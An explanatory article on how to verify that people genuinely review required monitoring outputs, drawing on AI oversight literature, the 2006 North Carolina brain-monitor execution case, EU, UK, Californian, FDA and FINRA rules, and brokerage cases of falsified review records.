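# How to verify that people review the monitoring outputs they are required to review

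## From an instrument to a person who acts on it

Monitoring means observing a process, continuously or at intervals, so that somebody can step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals monitor heart rhythms, prisons monitor people in their cells, banks monitor payments for signs of fraud, and companies that deploy AI systems monitor what those systems produce. Often a law, court order, licence or internal policy requires an organisation to monitor, and such a rule is called a monitoring mandate. The organisation usually complies by installing an instrument, such as a sensor, a camera or a program that flags unusual cases. A monitoring output is anything the instrument produces for a person to read, such as a number, a recording, a flagged case or an alert.

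Review means that a person reads a monitoring output, judges it and is able to act on that judgement. By this definition, a clerk who studies a refrigerator's temperature chart but is not allowed to adjust the refrigerator has not reviewed the chart, and neither has a manager with full authority who never looks at it.

A mandate can impose two duties, one to have the instrument and another to read what it produces. An inspector can check the first by looking at the device, but the reading takes a few minutes of someone's working day and is over before the inspector arrives. The European Union's AI Act separates the two duties, with one article on automatic logging and another on human oversight. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a log can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support oversight.

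### The chain of review

An instrument serves its purpose only if it is working, its output is delivered to a named person, and that person opens the output, attends to it, understands it and acts on it. These six links make up the chain of review. For example, a small clinic keeps vaccines in a refrigerator at between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. An electronic thermometer records the temperature every few minutes and sends a report each morning, and a nurse signs to confirm that she has reviewed it.

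If the thermometer's battery dies over the weekend, Monday's report will have no readings from Saturday on, and the gap will reveal the fault. A probe that has slipped out behind the refrigerator is harder to catch, because it keeps producing steady, believable numbers. Readings from a second thermometer would expose the problem.

A working thermometer is of little use if its reports go to a nurse who has left the clinic. Comparing the distribution list with the current staff list would reveal the problem. It is less obvious whether outputs reach a reviewer when software decides which items that person sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence, although its experiment did not test how well reviewers performed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed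 design for networks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), routes each request to an accountable role rather than to a generic "human". It also treats an unavailable human as a failure that needs a planned response, such as a substitute approver or a safe stop.

Even when a report is sent to the right address, the nurse may leave it unread among ninety other messages. An access log, which records who opened which file and when, would show this. But if she opens the report while talking on the telephone, scrolls to the bottom and signs, the log shows only that she opened it. Detecting this requires measuring the time between opening and signing. Four seconds for a two-page chart would be strong evidence that she did not review it, but ten minutes would not prove that she did, since a file can stay open on a screen that nobody is looking at.

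Someone can also review an output carefully and still fail to act on it correctly. A temporary nurse may see on the chart that the temperature rose to 11 degrees in the night and wrongly assume that somebody opened the door. To discover the mistake, the clinic needs her to explain the rise in her own words, so that a colleague can compare her explanation with the chart. Or she may understand what happened but do nothing, because only the practice manager may discard stock and he is on holiday. The evidence that someone acted, such as an entry in the stock book, a repair order or a telephone call, is mostly outside the monitoring system. Janssen finds the same gap in the logs of AI agents. Whether a human could intervene depends on who had the authority at that moment and how much time there was, and a list of only the executed actions includes neither.

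Each of these records is evidence for only one link in the chain. Unbroken temperature data are not evidence that the report reached anyone, and proof that the nurse opened it is not evidence that she took it in. But a later step can sometimes be evidence that the earlier ones happened. If the nurse discards the vaccines at eight in the morning and notes that they stood at 11 degrees from two until five, she almost certainly got that from the chart, so the thermometer ran, the report arrived and she read it. This inference works only when the action depends on something she could not easily have learned elsewhere. If she had discarded the vials because the refrigerator felt warm, that would not be evidence about the report. Evidence of this kind is also scarce, because most mornings call for no action.

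*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to reach a similar sequence for AI systems. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires that the overseer be able to act and that the intervention be feasible in the circumstances. The framework does not treat opening the output as a separate step. This matters little for designing an oversight role, but verification should separate the step because computers record it more readily than any other human step, so people most easily mistake it for review.

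### Why a lapsed review is hard to notice

When a sensor breaks, the readings usually stop, and anyone who looks at the series can see the gap, even without understanding the process. But when a person stops reviewing the outputs, the signatures and timestamps usually continue. A nurse who has given up reading the chart still signs every morning, because signing takes a second and doesn't depend on anything in the chart.

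Under Janssen's definition, a record answers a yes-or-no question about particular events if some procedure, applied to the record, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. Suppose the question is whether a nurse read the chart on Tuesday, and the record is a signature sheet. If she signs whether or not she reads the chart, the sheet is identical in both cases, so any procedure applied to it gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one. A tamper-evident log, which exposes any later alteration, does not help, because it can establish that nobody changed Tuesday's entry, but the entry was uninformative when she made it.

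Janssen stresses that the definition applies only to findings about specific events, not to questions about a pattern of behaviour, such as whether a clinic reviews its charts well. Janssen builds on it a wider criterion for what a log must contain before it can support a legal finding, but this criterion rests on constructed examples. Janssen has designed an experiment with three panels of experts to test the criterion but has not yet reported results.

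Reviews are also hard to verify because a good review normally changes nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate, without whom the process yields no decision, from one who acts as a switch and can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. When the person at the switch watches closely and rightly leaves the process alone, her attention has no effect on that output, though it could have changed the outcome had the output been defective. An attentive supervisor and an absent one may therefore leave identical results on an ordinary day. A gate at least creates a record, because the process waits for a person to click, but that person can click without reading what they are approving. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that a long run of unchanged approvals may reflect a strong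 model or a review that has become a formality, and that the two should not be confused.

Reviews can lapse without anyone deciding to skip them. Reviewers may check less because the system has been reliable so far (automation complacency), or they may have more to read than they have time for. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI outputs, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. The paper predicts this excess wherever submitters can easily increase their output while review capacity grows slowly. For example, an analyst might receive 600 flagged payments a day, each needing three minutes of review. Reviewing them all properly would take thirty hours, but clicking through them at two seconds each would take twenty minutes. The record could therefore show every payment as reviewed on a day when the analyst could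 not have properly reviewed most of them.

### Ceremonial and substantive review

A signature can stand for either of two kinds of review. In *LAAF*, a survey of 122 studies on accountability for large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe ceremonial review as formal sign-off and substantive review as actively questioning the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. They report repeated warnings in the studies that substantive review decays into ceremonial review when reviewers are overloaded or the output is sufficiently fluent.

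Kasneci and Kasneci use a related term, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements in which people nominally supervise a system but lack the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement. Even a conscientious reviewer can be stuck in such an arrangement. The idea overlaps with ceremonial review, but that term describes how a reviewer behaves, and she can review ceremonially even with ample time and full authority. Evidence that she had enough time, information and authority therefore shows only that a substantive review was possible.

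In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold that a person is effective in oversight if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in relevant ways, and corresponds to the last link of the chain. Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the available interventions and their consequences, so it covers most of the links from delivery to understanding. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises it, includes retaining one's attention. Fitting intentions correspond to no link in the chain and leave no obvious record, since a nurse who does not much care whether the vaccines spoil can produce the same paperwork as one who does.

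On this view, a person's place in the workflow is very little evidence that they oversee it. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to intervene where necessary, which excludes a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without genuine judgement. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for reassuring people with little examination of what the human does, and repeats an earlier warning that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. If that is right, ceremonial review can do damage beyond the errors it misses, because it gives others a reason to stop checking.

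There is less agreement on how to tell the two kinds apart. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) starts from the premise that declaring oversight does not prove it happens. It proposes examining, among other things, how often and why reviewers reject outputs, how long they spend and what training they have had, and adds that such figures need to be accompanied by qualitative review of individual cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models write and test, pairs each condition of effective review with an indicator that should reveal when the condition fails. For example, it checks whether reviewers have the necessary information by auditing decision records for missing fields. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no existing instrument for "oversight substantiveness", which they define as whether review meaningfully alters outputs. That definition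 seems too narrow, because a careful reviewer of a reliable system alters very little and her review would be classed as ceremonial. Whether she would have altered a bad output is a better test, though it is much harder to observe.

### Attestation, acknowledgement and audit trail

An organisation that has to show that a review took place usually produces an attestation, which is the reviewer's own statement, by signature or click, that she carried it out. In computing, "remote attestation" means cryptographic evidence of what software a machine is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses this technique to make automated scoring checkable, but acknowledges that it does not ensure good human oversight, which depends on the reviewers' competence and the institution's incentives.

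An acknowledgement is a recorded action that marks an alert as received, whether or not anybody read it. A nurse who presses a button to silence the refrigerator's alarm has acknowledged the alarm but has not said anything about the temperature, so her employer would be wrong to count the button press as a review.

Both usually end up as entries in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what in a system, which the organisation keeps so that others can check it later. An ordinary log may not be enough for this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* separates logs, which software emits as it runs, from audit records, which carry requirements for retention, access, integrity and accountability. Its record of a human decision includes the approver's identity and authority, the information presented to her, the decision, the time and any modifications. An investigator could use this record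 to establish what was on the screen, but not what the approver understood from it. The philosophical idea of meaningful human control, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it, so meeting that standard takes evidence of understanding beyond the audit trail.

Methods of checking a review test different steps between the instrument's output and a person acting on it. On a physical round, such as an officer's walk past a row of cells, arriving at the cell is the equivalent of opening a file.

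| Method | Link it tests |
|---|---|
| Log and alert design | Working; delivered |
| Signed sheets | Opened, on the signer's word alone |
| Scanners at checkpoints | Opened |
| Access logs | Opened |
| Video comparison | Opened; in part, attended to |
| Reading times | Attended to |
| Planted cases | Attended to; understood |
| Second reviews and spot checks | Understood |
| Override rates | Acted on |

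## The court-ordered brain monitor in North Carolina's executions

In April 2006 a federal judge allowed North Carolina to execute Willie Brown based on a plan to track his consciousness with a brain monitor that a nurse and a physician would read. Seven months later the prison warden testified that the physician's only role had been "to be present". The monitor showed one number on a screen, and the court had not arranged any way to check whether anyone looked at it.

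### The claim and the first order

North Carolina executed prisoners with three drugs in sequence. Sodium pentothal, a fast-acting barbiturate, put the prisoner to sleep, pancuronium bromide paralysed him, and potassium chloride stopped his heart. Brown, a prisoner at Central Prison in Raleigh, sued on 27 February 2006, arguing that the first drug might fail. If it did, he would feel himself suffocate and feel the third drug burn, but he would be unable to move or cry out, and onlookers would see him lying still. In *Brief of Appellant*, his lawyers, Cowan and Loyek (2006), added that members of the warden's staff with no medical training pushed the syringes from behind a curtain, where they could not see whether the needle was still in the vein.

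The state considered the risk negligible. Its lawyers, Pitman and Smith (2006), wrote in *Brief of the Appellees Opposing Appellant's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the full dose of 3,000 milligrams would leave all but about one person in ten billion unconscious. That estimate, from the state's medical expert, Mark Dershwitz, assumes that the drug reaches the bloodstream, and Brown worried that it might not.

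On 7 April Judge Malcolm Howard found "substantial questions" about the risk of pain. He let the execution go ahead on condition that people "with sufficient medical training" be present and accessible to Brown throughout. They had to ensure that he was unconscious before and during the injection of the second and third drugs, and give him medical care at once if he showed signs of waking. The order did not require them to be doctors. *Judges Set Hurdles for Lethal Injection* quotes the president of the state's society of anaesthesiologists, who thought the judge was plainly describing a physician, "specifically an anesthesiologist". Howard gave the state until noon on 12 April to explain whom it would use.

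### The state's offer and the court's acceptance

The state responded by buying a bispectral index (BIS) monitor, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through a strip of electrodes on the forehead and reduces it to a number between 0 and 100. A fully awake person scores close to 100, and 0 means the device detects no activity. Anaesthetists commonly aim for a reading between 40 and 60 during surgery. Under the state's revised protocol, the execution team could not inject the paralytic until the reading fell below 60. If it stayed at 60 or above, the team was to give more pentothal until it fell below 60.

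Anaesthetists objected to using the monitor's number alone. Brown's experts said that practitioners read it alongside blood pressure, heart rate and reflex movement, and the manufacturer advised in its manual against relying on it alone. According to Bioethics Today's *Calling Dr. Kevorkian. Or Rather, Not Calling Dr. Kevorkian*, the manufacturer's medical director called the monitor "not a stand-alone device" and said that the company had inadvertently sold one to the prison hospital.

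There was also experimental evidence against the monitor. Cowan and Loyek cited a study in which two BIS devices with electrodes on the same patient's forehead indicated different depths of anaesthesia 10.7% of the time. In another study, volunteers who received a paralysing drug and no anaesthetic stayed fully awake, yet their readings fell as low as 33. The state's threshold was 60, so those volunteers would have counted as unconscious, and a low reading after Brown's second injection would have been weak evidence that he was asleep. That February, Dershwitz himself had written in another case that it "would not be prudent" to recommend the monitor for lethal injections before somebody had tested it on an anaesthetised animal.

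An imperfect check on a dose that nearly always works is arguably better than no check. Howard took roughly this view on 17 April, when he accepted the plan and called the monitor an "independent check" on human error. Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina May Have Misled Federal Judge About Execution Procedures* quotes the order as accepting a plan for a licensed nurse and a licensed physician "to monitor" the prisoner's consciousness.

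The state's own wording was looser than Howard's order, which describes something two people would do. The state had told the court that the monitor would be placed where the nurse and the physician "can" observe it and read its values, which describes only the screen's position. Brown's lawyers also took the plan to mean that both would operate and interpret the device, so if the judge misread it, they did too.

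Brown appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which ruled against him 2–1 on 20 April. The majority gave no reasons. In his dissent in *Brown v. Beck* (2006), Judge Michael repeated the objections to using BIS alone. He added that the protocol included no steps for the nurse and physician to take if the reading stayed high. It also did not indicate that anyone would read the monitor after the paralytic was given, although Howard had found that the plan would keep Brown unconscious throughout. The Supreme Court declined to intervene that night. Brown was attached to the monitor when Warden Marvin Polk pronounced him dead at 2:11 a.m. on Friday 21 April, according to JURIST's *North Carolina execution carried out under brain-wave monitor check* (2006).

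### What the physician and the nurse did

BioEdge's *North Carolina Doctors Lend a Hand in Execution*, a news item on the execution, reported that the monitor had enabled a doctor to determine that Brown was unconscious. This claim seems to have been based only on the state's plan, since state law concealed the identities of the people involved, the monitor's screen was in a separate observation room, and a paralysed man looks much the same whether or not he is awake.

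Official paperwork would not have helped an outsider either. For *Did doctor monitor executions?*, Weigl (2007), a reporter at Raleigh's News & Observer, interviewed three doctors who had signed execution documents while waiting in the warden's office, without seeing the body. One of them, Obi Umesi, said someone would bring him a printout of the heart tracing and a death certificate that needed only his signature, until the last few executions. The signer was therefore certifying a death he had not observed, and the certificate contained nothing about the brain monitor.

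The first contrary evidence came in November 2006, when Polk testified in a deposition that a physician had attended the state's last two executions, those of Brown and Samuel Flippen, but had not monitored the BIS. The testimony became widely known in March 2007, when Umesi identified himself as the physician.

Umesi's accounts differ. In his deposition of 1 December 2006 he insisted that his only duty was to be present and to certify the death, but he also said he had looked at the brain monitor at both executions to see when the number dropped below 60. In the March interview he told Weigl that he had stood against the back wall, unable to see the screens clearly, and that the warden "asked nothing more than being present". Weigl's *Doctor details execution procedure* (2007) describes his testimony at a state administrative hearing in May. He said again that he could not see the screens,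 then conceded under cross-examination that he had looked at the readings, because the room was small.

Umesi's concession is probably the more reliable part of his account, because he made it twice under oath and it went against his professional interest. His colleagues might regard reading the monitor as taking part in an execution. He and Polk agree that nobody had given him the task. If the deposition is right, he watched the number fall to the threshold, which is close to a review, but it is unknown whether he would have spoken up if it had stopped at 70.

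What the nurse did is less clear. Umesi testified that a registered nurse was responsible for watching the brain monitor and reporting its reading to the warden. His lawyer said that at least two other medical professionals were in front of the machines. The nurse therefore probably read the monitor, but the evidence is a colleague's description of the nurse's duties. It does not include any reading the nurse reported, the time of a reading, or whether the warden waited for one before the paralytic was injected. The published summary of Polk's deposition covers only the physician.

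Whether the state broke its commitment depends partly on which of Howard's orders one reads. Pitman, for the state, maintained that Howard had never explicitly said a doctor would monitor consciousness. That fits the order of 7 April, which a sufficiently trained nurse might have satisfied. It fits the order of 17 April much less well, because there Howard relied on a plan involving both a nurse and a physician. Howard's law clerk told Weigl that the judge had looked back at his order and "thinks it's clear".

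In August 2007 Fred Morrison, the administrative judge who had heard Umesi in May, found that "the doctor did not observe the inmate nor did he monitor vital signs". He also wrote that the promise of a doctor's participation had persuaded Howard to allow the execution. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal injection judge rules that North Carolina failed to follow new execution plan*, Morrison was the first judge in the dispute to find that the state had not made the changes it promised. The case before him, however, was about whether state officials should have heard the prisoners' lawyers before approving a newer protocol, and the quoted finding does not cover the nurse's conduct.

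### A duty that the reader's profession forbids

The state knew that doctors might refuse. Two months before Brown's execution, anaesthesiologists in California had withdrawn from an execution on learning that they would have to respond if the prisoner woke. Pitman and Smith cited this episode and the American Medical Association's policy against taking part in executions to argue against requiring an anaesthetist, on the grounds that few medical professionals would agree to participate. But the same policy covered the physician who was supposed to read the BIS monitor, and they did not explain in their brief why that physician would be willing. Cowan and Loyek came close to this problem when they argued that if the state could find a physician and a nurse to observe the monitor, the ethical conflict could not be much of an obstacle.

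On 18 January 2007 the North Carolina Medical Board made the conflict explicit in a policy, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* summarises. The board would not discipline a doctor merely for being present at an execution, because state law required a physician's presence, but it might discipline one who monitored vital signs "in any way". Less than three weeks later the state approved a protocol that required a physician to monitor the prisoner's "essential body functions". Umesi testified that he would not do it. In March the prison system told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman because no physician would risk discipline, and the court cancelled the execution date. The prison system also sued the board and won, finally in the state's Supreme Court in 2009, but North Carolina has not executed anyone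 since 2006.

The conflict also changes how to read the testimony. People who skip a duty usually have a reason to claim they performed it, as when a prison officer signs for rounds he never made. Umesi instead had a reason to say he had not monitored, whether or not he had. The state had the opposite incentive because it had to satisfy a court order. A record made at the time would have been more reliable than either side's recollection.

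### The case along the chain of review

The orders helped most with the earliest steps in the monitoring. The state had to have a monitor, attach it to Brown and put the screen where medically qualified people could see it, and the available accounts agree that it did. There was also a scientific dispute over whether the monitor's number measured what the state thought it did, which no log could have settled.

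The court did less to ensure that its order reached the people who had to carry it out, because it accepted two job titles instead of two identified people. Howard had found Brown's demand for more detail unreasonable, partly because the medical staff's identities were confidential. But a court can hold someone to a duty without publishing their name. Umesi gave his deposition as "Team Member 3", by telephone, through a device that altered his voice. Before the execution, the court could have asked him for a sealed statement that he had read the order and agreed to monitor the patient's consciousness.

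Attestations are normally weak evidence, but such a statement would have been quite informative because the signer would have been agreeing to something his profession condemned. Umesi said he did not learn what the judge had expected until February 2007, and that he then refused to attend any more executions. If anyone had asked him in April 2006, he would probably have refused then, and Howard would have known that the plan had no physician.

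For the next two links, opening the output and attending to it, the court had only the state's word. To test it, the nurse could have written down the monitor's number and the time before each drug, and the prison could have kept the sheet with a printout from the monitor, so that a comparison would reveal invented figures. This would not have been an unusual demand, since the prison already printed the heart tracing for the death certificate. The court also took it on trust that the staff would understand the output. Howard found that the nurse and the physician "will be satisfactorily trained", but Cowan and Loyek pointed out that the record contained no evidence of any training on the device. A training record would at least have shown that they had been taught what the number meant and how it could mislead.

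The last step, acting on the output, needed a stop rule, and the protocol's was incomplete. It said when to continue and when to give more pentothal, but it didn't limit the extra doses or make anyone responsible for stopping the execution. A nurse anaesthetist who had toured the chamber warned that a vein could rupture, which would let the drug collect in the surrounding tissue. Giving more of it would not necessarily help. The team's move to the second drug is not good evidence that anyone had told them the reading, because the first dose nearly always works and they might have continued on schedule anyway. The February 2007 protocol had a clearer stop rule. If the physician saw signs of suffering, he was to tell the warden, who would stop the execution, and staff would try to revive the prisoner. Umesi said he would not perform this more explicit duty.

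Some rules define in advance what counts as evidence of review. Howard required the state to describe its plan before the execution but did not require it to report afterwards on what had happened. He dismissed the case as moot in mid-May 2006, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Beck* lists no filing by the state between the execution and the dismissal. The state could have sent him a one-page report of who had read the monitor, when, and with what result well before August, when it executed Flippen on the same assurance.

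## What rules accept as proof of review

Judge Howard required a plan from North Carolina before the execution but no report after it. Lawmakers and regulators also have to decide what proof to require when they write standing rules, and their requirements vary widely. Under the weakest rules, an organisation complies by installing a log and naming a person to oversee the system. Under the strongest, it must record each item someone reviewed, who reviewed it, when, and what the organisation did about any problem.

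### Logs and overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is near the weak end. Its Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 cover logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

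Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Both duties mainly concern what the system did rather than who read the log.

Article 14 mostly regulates how systems are designed for human oversight. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These abilities don't prove that review took place, since a loan officer could have all of them without ever reading a score.

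Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A bank that did no monitoring would break the law. But none of the four articles imposes a general duty to record that a person looked at an output, so the bank could still show an inspector a training certificate and six months of machine logs.

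The Act comes closest to requiring such proof for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people, the database and the input that produced the match. An investigator could use these details to repeat the comparison and judge whether two careful people would have confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Authorities are most likely to use the technology in these fields.

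### British and Californian tests of human involvement

British and Californian law put extra duties on organisations that let computers make important decisions about people. Many of these duties do not apply if a human is genuinely involved. This gives organisations a reason to claim that their staff review the outputs, so the law has to define what counts as review.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Act gives little detail on what "meaningful" means, beyond requiring organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider other relevant information, and have the authority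 and competence to override the system.

The ICO's *Human review* audit toolkit lists what an organisation should be able to show, including a manageable caseload for each reviewer, tests on a sample of decisions, and a log of every AI decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons. An empty override log could mean either that the system is reliable or that nobody is reviewing its decisions. A later item is more useful because it covers all review decisions and the considerations behind them. The ICO also suggests an optional "mystery shopping" exercise, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The toolkit is guidance for audits, so a company that lacks one of these records hasn't necessarily broken the law.

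California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the automated technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending, housing or employment decisions, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

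This definition covers most of the chain of review, and someone who approves outputs without reading them fails it. But it does not specify any record that a business must keep to show that its reviewers meet it. Suppose a lender does not give applicants the notice that the regulations require for automated decisions, because it says its loan officers analyse every score. A regulator who doubted the claim would have to find out what the loan officers did, perhaps from records that the lender had no specific duty to create.

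### Audit-trail review in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for longer, because a factory's computers can produce a report that omits failed tests. For example, an analyst who measures a drug's purity might get a failing result, delete it and run the sample again, so that the final report contains only the passing result. The software's audit trail would show the deletion, but someone would have to read the trail to find it.

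In *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document on good manufacturing practice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that whoever is responsible for reviewing a record should also review its audit trail, which logs changes to the record's data. The FDA compares this to looking at the crossings-out on a paper record. The audit trail should be reviewed as often as the regulations require for the record itself, so if the quality unit must review data before the factory releases a batch, the audit trail for that data should also be reviewed before release. Where the regulations set no frequency, the company should choose one based on its knowledge of the process and the risks.

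The guidance is not binding, but the underlying regulations are. For laboratory records, they require a second person's initials or signature to show that this person has reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. The proof is therefore an attestation, though by someone other than the analyst who did the work. A signature on the whole record doesn't show whether the second person opened the audit trail or only read the printed result.

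Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems. The 2011 version requires audit trails to be available in an intelligible form and "regularly reviewed", but does not specify what would prove that a review took place. The European Commission published a much more detailed draft revision for consultation in July 2025. Under the draft, the people who review an audit trail should not have been directly involved in the work it covers.

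PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, publishes a guide for inspectors. Under the guide, companies should have a written procedure for reviewing audit trails. Someone should review the critical audit trails independently, together with the other records of the operation, before the company releases the batch. An inspector can ask for the procedure, the signed review and the audit trail, and compare them. If the trail contains a deleted test that the signed review doesn't mention, the review was either careless or never happened. If the trail contains nothing suspicious, the inspector can't tell from this comparison whether anyone reviewed it, and the signature is the only evidence that someone did.

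### FINRA's rule on business messages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, has one of the most explicit requirements. Firms must review customer correspondence and internal messages about their securities and investment banking business. A licensed supervisor, called a registered principal, is responsible for the reviews and must document them in writing.

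FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires, in Rule 3110.07, a record that clearly identifies the reviewer, the message, the date of review, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue the reviewer found. The record can be electronic or on paper. The rule also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," so a firm cannot rely on an access log alone.

The rule sets a higher standard for the review than for the record of it. The firm has to record an action only when the reviewer finds a significant problem. For an ordinary message, the record is a name, a message and a date. The software could fill these in when the reviewer clicks a button, even if she only opened the message without reviewing it.

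FINRA describes stricter evidence elsewhere in the same rule, for the annual compliance meeting that firms must hold. A firm that replaces the meeting with an online broadcast must ensure that each person attends all of it. The rule gives an example that uses individual passwords, software that tracks the time each person spends, clicks during the broadcast and an attestation at the end. Rule 3110.07 doesn't mention time tracking, so a firm could follow it without knowing how long its supervisors spent reviewing emails.

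Much of the mandatory review also involves no person. Firms can use software that searches messages for suspicious words and selects some of them for further review. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) allows the software's electronic record that it screened the rest to serve as evidence of review. A firm that handles millions of messages probably can't avoid this, and the supervisor remains responsible for any deficiency in the software's criteria. But a firm can lawfully report that it has reviewed all its messages when people have read very few of them.

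A supervisor may delegate the reading to someone who isn't registered, but she remains responsible for it. She must take reasonable steps to ensure the work is done properly and keep enough evidence to demonstrate overall control.

### Records of reviews that did not happen

In April 2026 Great Point Capital, a Chicago brokerage, settled a case about supervisors who had approved misleading emails. According to FINRA (2026), one of the firm's representatives had sent retail customers more than a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated statements about private investments, and dozens of them falsely described him as an investment banker. FindKnowDo's summary, *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, adds that the firm's system had flagged 130 of the emails and that supervisors marked all of them "compliant" without escalating them or reviewing them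 further. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The emails themselves were the best evidence that the reviews had failed. An investigator could read one in which the representative called himself an investment banker, check that he had no such registration, and see that a supervisor had found nothing wrong. This comparison does not show why the review failed. The supervisors may have clicked through the emails without reading them, or they may have read them and decided not to trouble a colleague. The settlement did not depend on the reason, because a firm has to supervise reasonably and would have failed to do so in either case.

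Great Point's handling of trading alerts would have been harder to check in this way because its written procedures did not specify what staff should evaluate in an alert or when they should escalate it. Without such a standard, it is difficult to show that someone was wrong to close an alert. The procedures also did not require anyone to review decisions to close alerts. As part of the settlement, a senior manager had to certify in writing within 90 days that the firm had fixed the problems. This certification was also a sign-off, like the unreliable ones that preceded it, but it went to a regulator that already had reason to check it.

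*Summertime Regulatory Climate Heats Up* (Shafir, 2022), a post for a company that sells message-archiving software, describes a firm that reviewed only 3% of the emails containing a search term that required review. The reviewers generally looked only at the subject lines of those emails. The firm paid a $175,000 fine. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $3.25 million in April 2026 after FINRA found that it had not acted reasonably on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers. It has also paid more than $55 million to customers who complained. Like Great Point, it settled without admitting or denying the findings.

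A review record can name the wrong reviewer. FINRA found that MCAP, a New York brokerage, had let some principals review their own messages for about seven years. One principal had also used a colleague's login to submit more than 75 regulatory forms, so the colleague appeared to have handled them. Review records that identify people by login have the same weakness as those filings. MCAP settled without admitting or denying the findings.

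FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024) is the most detailed public account of false review records. Centeno worked in compliance at the brokerage Canaccord Genuity, where he was supposed to read daily exception reports, which list trades that might break the rules. Rule 3110.07 covers messages, not exception reports, so the case was based on a general duty of honourable conduct. The hearing panel found that he had falsely marked 383 reports as reviewed.

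For most of the reports, Centeno logged into a surveillance platform, opened a report and clicked a button labelled "Reviewed". The platform automatically recorded who he was, which report he marked and when, so each entry had the basic details that Rule 3110.07 requires for a message. The dates showed that he often marked reports weeks or months late. The platform also recorded how long he spent, which Rule 3110.07 does not require. On 6 May 2019 he marked 25 reports containing 46,024 trades in about five minutes. Reading them at one second per trade would have taken nearly thirteen hours.

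Review times alone would not have exposed every false entry. In September 2021, after his superiors had asked about his reviews, Centeno marked 27 reports of another type as reviewed and spent an average of 13 minutes on each. The reports contained 584 trades, which left more than half a minute for each trade, so the record looks like that of a conscientious reviewer. At the hearing he admitted that he had not reviewed those reports either.

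For a fifth type of report, staff documented their reviews by initialling a spreadsheet. When his superiors asked to see the documentation, Centeno added a column and initialled 137 reports from the previous year, choosing them at random because he had told his supervisor that he reviewed them "sporadically". The sheet looked plausible, but the file's metadata showed that he had made the entries in September 2021.

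Canaccord could have noticed the problem much earlier by counting the entries, without judging whether any particular review was genuine. Over four years Centeno was responsible for 3,063 reports and marked only 979 as reviewed, whether or not he had actually reviewed them. In 2020 he marked reports on just two days. He argued that the firm had given him too little training, guidance and supervision. The panel suspended him for twelve months and fined him $10,000. Jarvis (2025), in *FINRA Fines Ex-Canaccord Compliance Head Over Monitoring*, reported that FINRA later suspended the firm's former chief compliance officer and the former head of its trading compliance group over alleged surveillance lapses, and fined them a combined $15,000.

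### Whether better evidence can repair an oversight rule

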